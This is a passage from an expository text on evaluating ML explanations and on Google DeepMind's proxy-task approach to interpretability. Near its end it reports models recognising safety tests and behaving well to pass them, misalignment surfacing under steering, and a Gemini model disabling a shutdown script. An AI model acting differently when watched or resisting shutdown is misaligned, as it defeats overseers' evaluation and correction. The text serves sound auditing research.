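Finding a real fault may not lead to a better model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, states that explanations had yet to be used successfully for debugging, and that it was unclear how they could help an engineer fix a general problem. This seems too harsh if debugging includes finding the fault, since the edited pictures leave little doubt that the classifier relied on the horse tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues did not report a corrected classifier that did better on new photographs, so the claim is fairer if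 debugging means repairing the model.

### Measuring the gain at each step

To find out whether an explanation is worth using, a team can compare

gain = result with the explanation − result with the best alternative for the same effort

What counts as a result depends on the stage of the work.

During **data collection**, an explanation of a trial model can lead a team to gather different data. The X-ray maps, for instance, are a reason to collect positive and negative images from the same hospitals. The team can then measure how much the retrained model improves at hospitals that supplied no training images. A team can also test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If such a model can tell positive from negative images, the collection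 contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. It only finds shortcuts that someone thought to test for, while a saliency map might point to an unexpected one.

When **cleaning the data**, a team can use explanations to look for errors like the false ages in Kaur's exercise. To test whether explanations help, it can add known errors and count how many of them people find in an hour with and without explanations. Automatic checks are an obvious alternative. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that summarises large image collections and suggests which images a person should review.

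**Feature choice** came up when a data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that 5 features might work as well as 60. Attributions could suggest which five to keep. The team could measure the gain by training one model on those five and another on five chosen by a simpler method, such as correlation with the outcome, then comparing the models on new data. Attributions could leave out education altogether if two features record it, because each may receive only half the credit.

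An explanation can also change how engineers **train** a model. The company with the smile detector had another model meant to detect raised cheeks, but heatmaps showed that it was using the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could add pictures of raised cheeks without smiles to the training data and measure accuracy on other such pictures. A fair comparison would also need a model trained with the same number of extra pictures chosen at random. To detect drowsiness, the company trained separate networks for signs such as yawning or closed eyes and combined their outputs with a simple model, which made it easier to see which signs had affected the result.

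Before release, reviewers can use explanations to decide whether to block a model. To test whether this helps, a bank could give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty models, show explanations to half of the reviewers, and count how many faulty and sound models each half blocked. The survey by Kaur and colleagues is a reason for caution, because many data scientists were willing to release a model even after seeing charts with scrambled names. Some checks don't require explanations. Financial institutions told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted to know whether small changes to an application cause large changes in the output, which they can find out by running the model.

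**Monitoring** begins once the model is in use and its inputs start to change. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted but wanted to know which of the drifting features affected the model's predictions. An alarm could give more weight to features with high attributions. The team would compare it with an alarm based on drift alone, measuring how early each went off before accuracy fell and how many false alarms each gave.

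Such an alarm could fail for the loan model, in which high utilization adds to the score only when the applicant also has a short credit history. If few past applicants had short histories, the average attribution for utilization would be close to zero, and the alarm would give it little weight. If many young people with short histories then began to apply, utilization would affect many more scores.

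### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

A Google DeepMind team now judges its work in a similar way, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team studies language models through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a neural network carries out. It had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, which would have supplied the account of a model's real reasons that explanations otherwise lack. It dropped this as its main aim because progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own. Newer models also behaved in ways that made more practical questions worth studying.

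The team now starts with a practical goal and chooses a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that it expects to track progress towards that goal. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complex ones only if those fail.

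Its experience with sparse autoencoders helped convince the team. These networks split a model's internal activity into features and rebuild it from a few of them. For much of 2024, the team judged them by how accurately they rebuilt the activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew whether a smaller but still nonzero error meant that the features were more useful.

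The results on practical tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

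Its main example of the new approach comes from another company. By Google DeepMind's account, Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, which they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In symbols,

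h′ = h − c·v

where h is the model's internal activity, v the direction associated with being tested, and c the strength of the change. With this direction subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

The intervention was useful to the auditors even though they understood little of what was happening inside the model. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because subtracting a direction might cause bad behaviour as a side effect instead of revealing how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

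It also warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task may do well on it without solving the problem it stands for. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and miss lies that come without one. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, and to try their methods on different data.

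Critics of the new approach argued that researchers could end up pursuing good scores instead of understanding. They said that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. One critic believed that AI research had already made this mistake when it stopped trying to understand thought and pursued results that were easier to measure.

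The team replied that a task can test understanding. In one of its studies, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its work or allow the shutdown. The team predicted that clearer instructions would solve the problem, and once the model was told that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team also accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many were already doing so.

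This is a good answer for questions that someone has already thought to ask, but it is less convincing for unexpected discoveries. The Anthropic researchers who audited Sonnet explore freely and find tasks useful mainly as a final check. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues called for researchers to test explanations on the tasks they are meant for, but they aimed this demand mainly at methods that claim to help users, not at research meant mainly to understand neural networks.

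The 2026 AuditBench results support the advice to try simple methods first, because the best tools simply got a model to write more varied text. Claude Mythos 5.2 tended to consider whether it was being tested, so the problem from the Sonnet audit remained.

The warning about proxies was also relevant. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that had helped auditors find planted faults and found that they did not improve an agent's predictions about natural behaviour.
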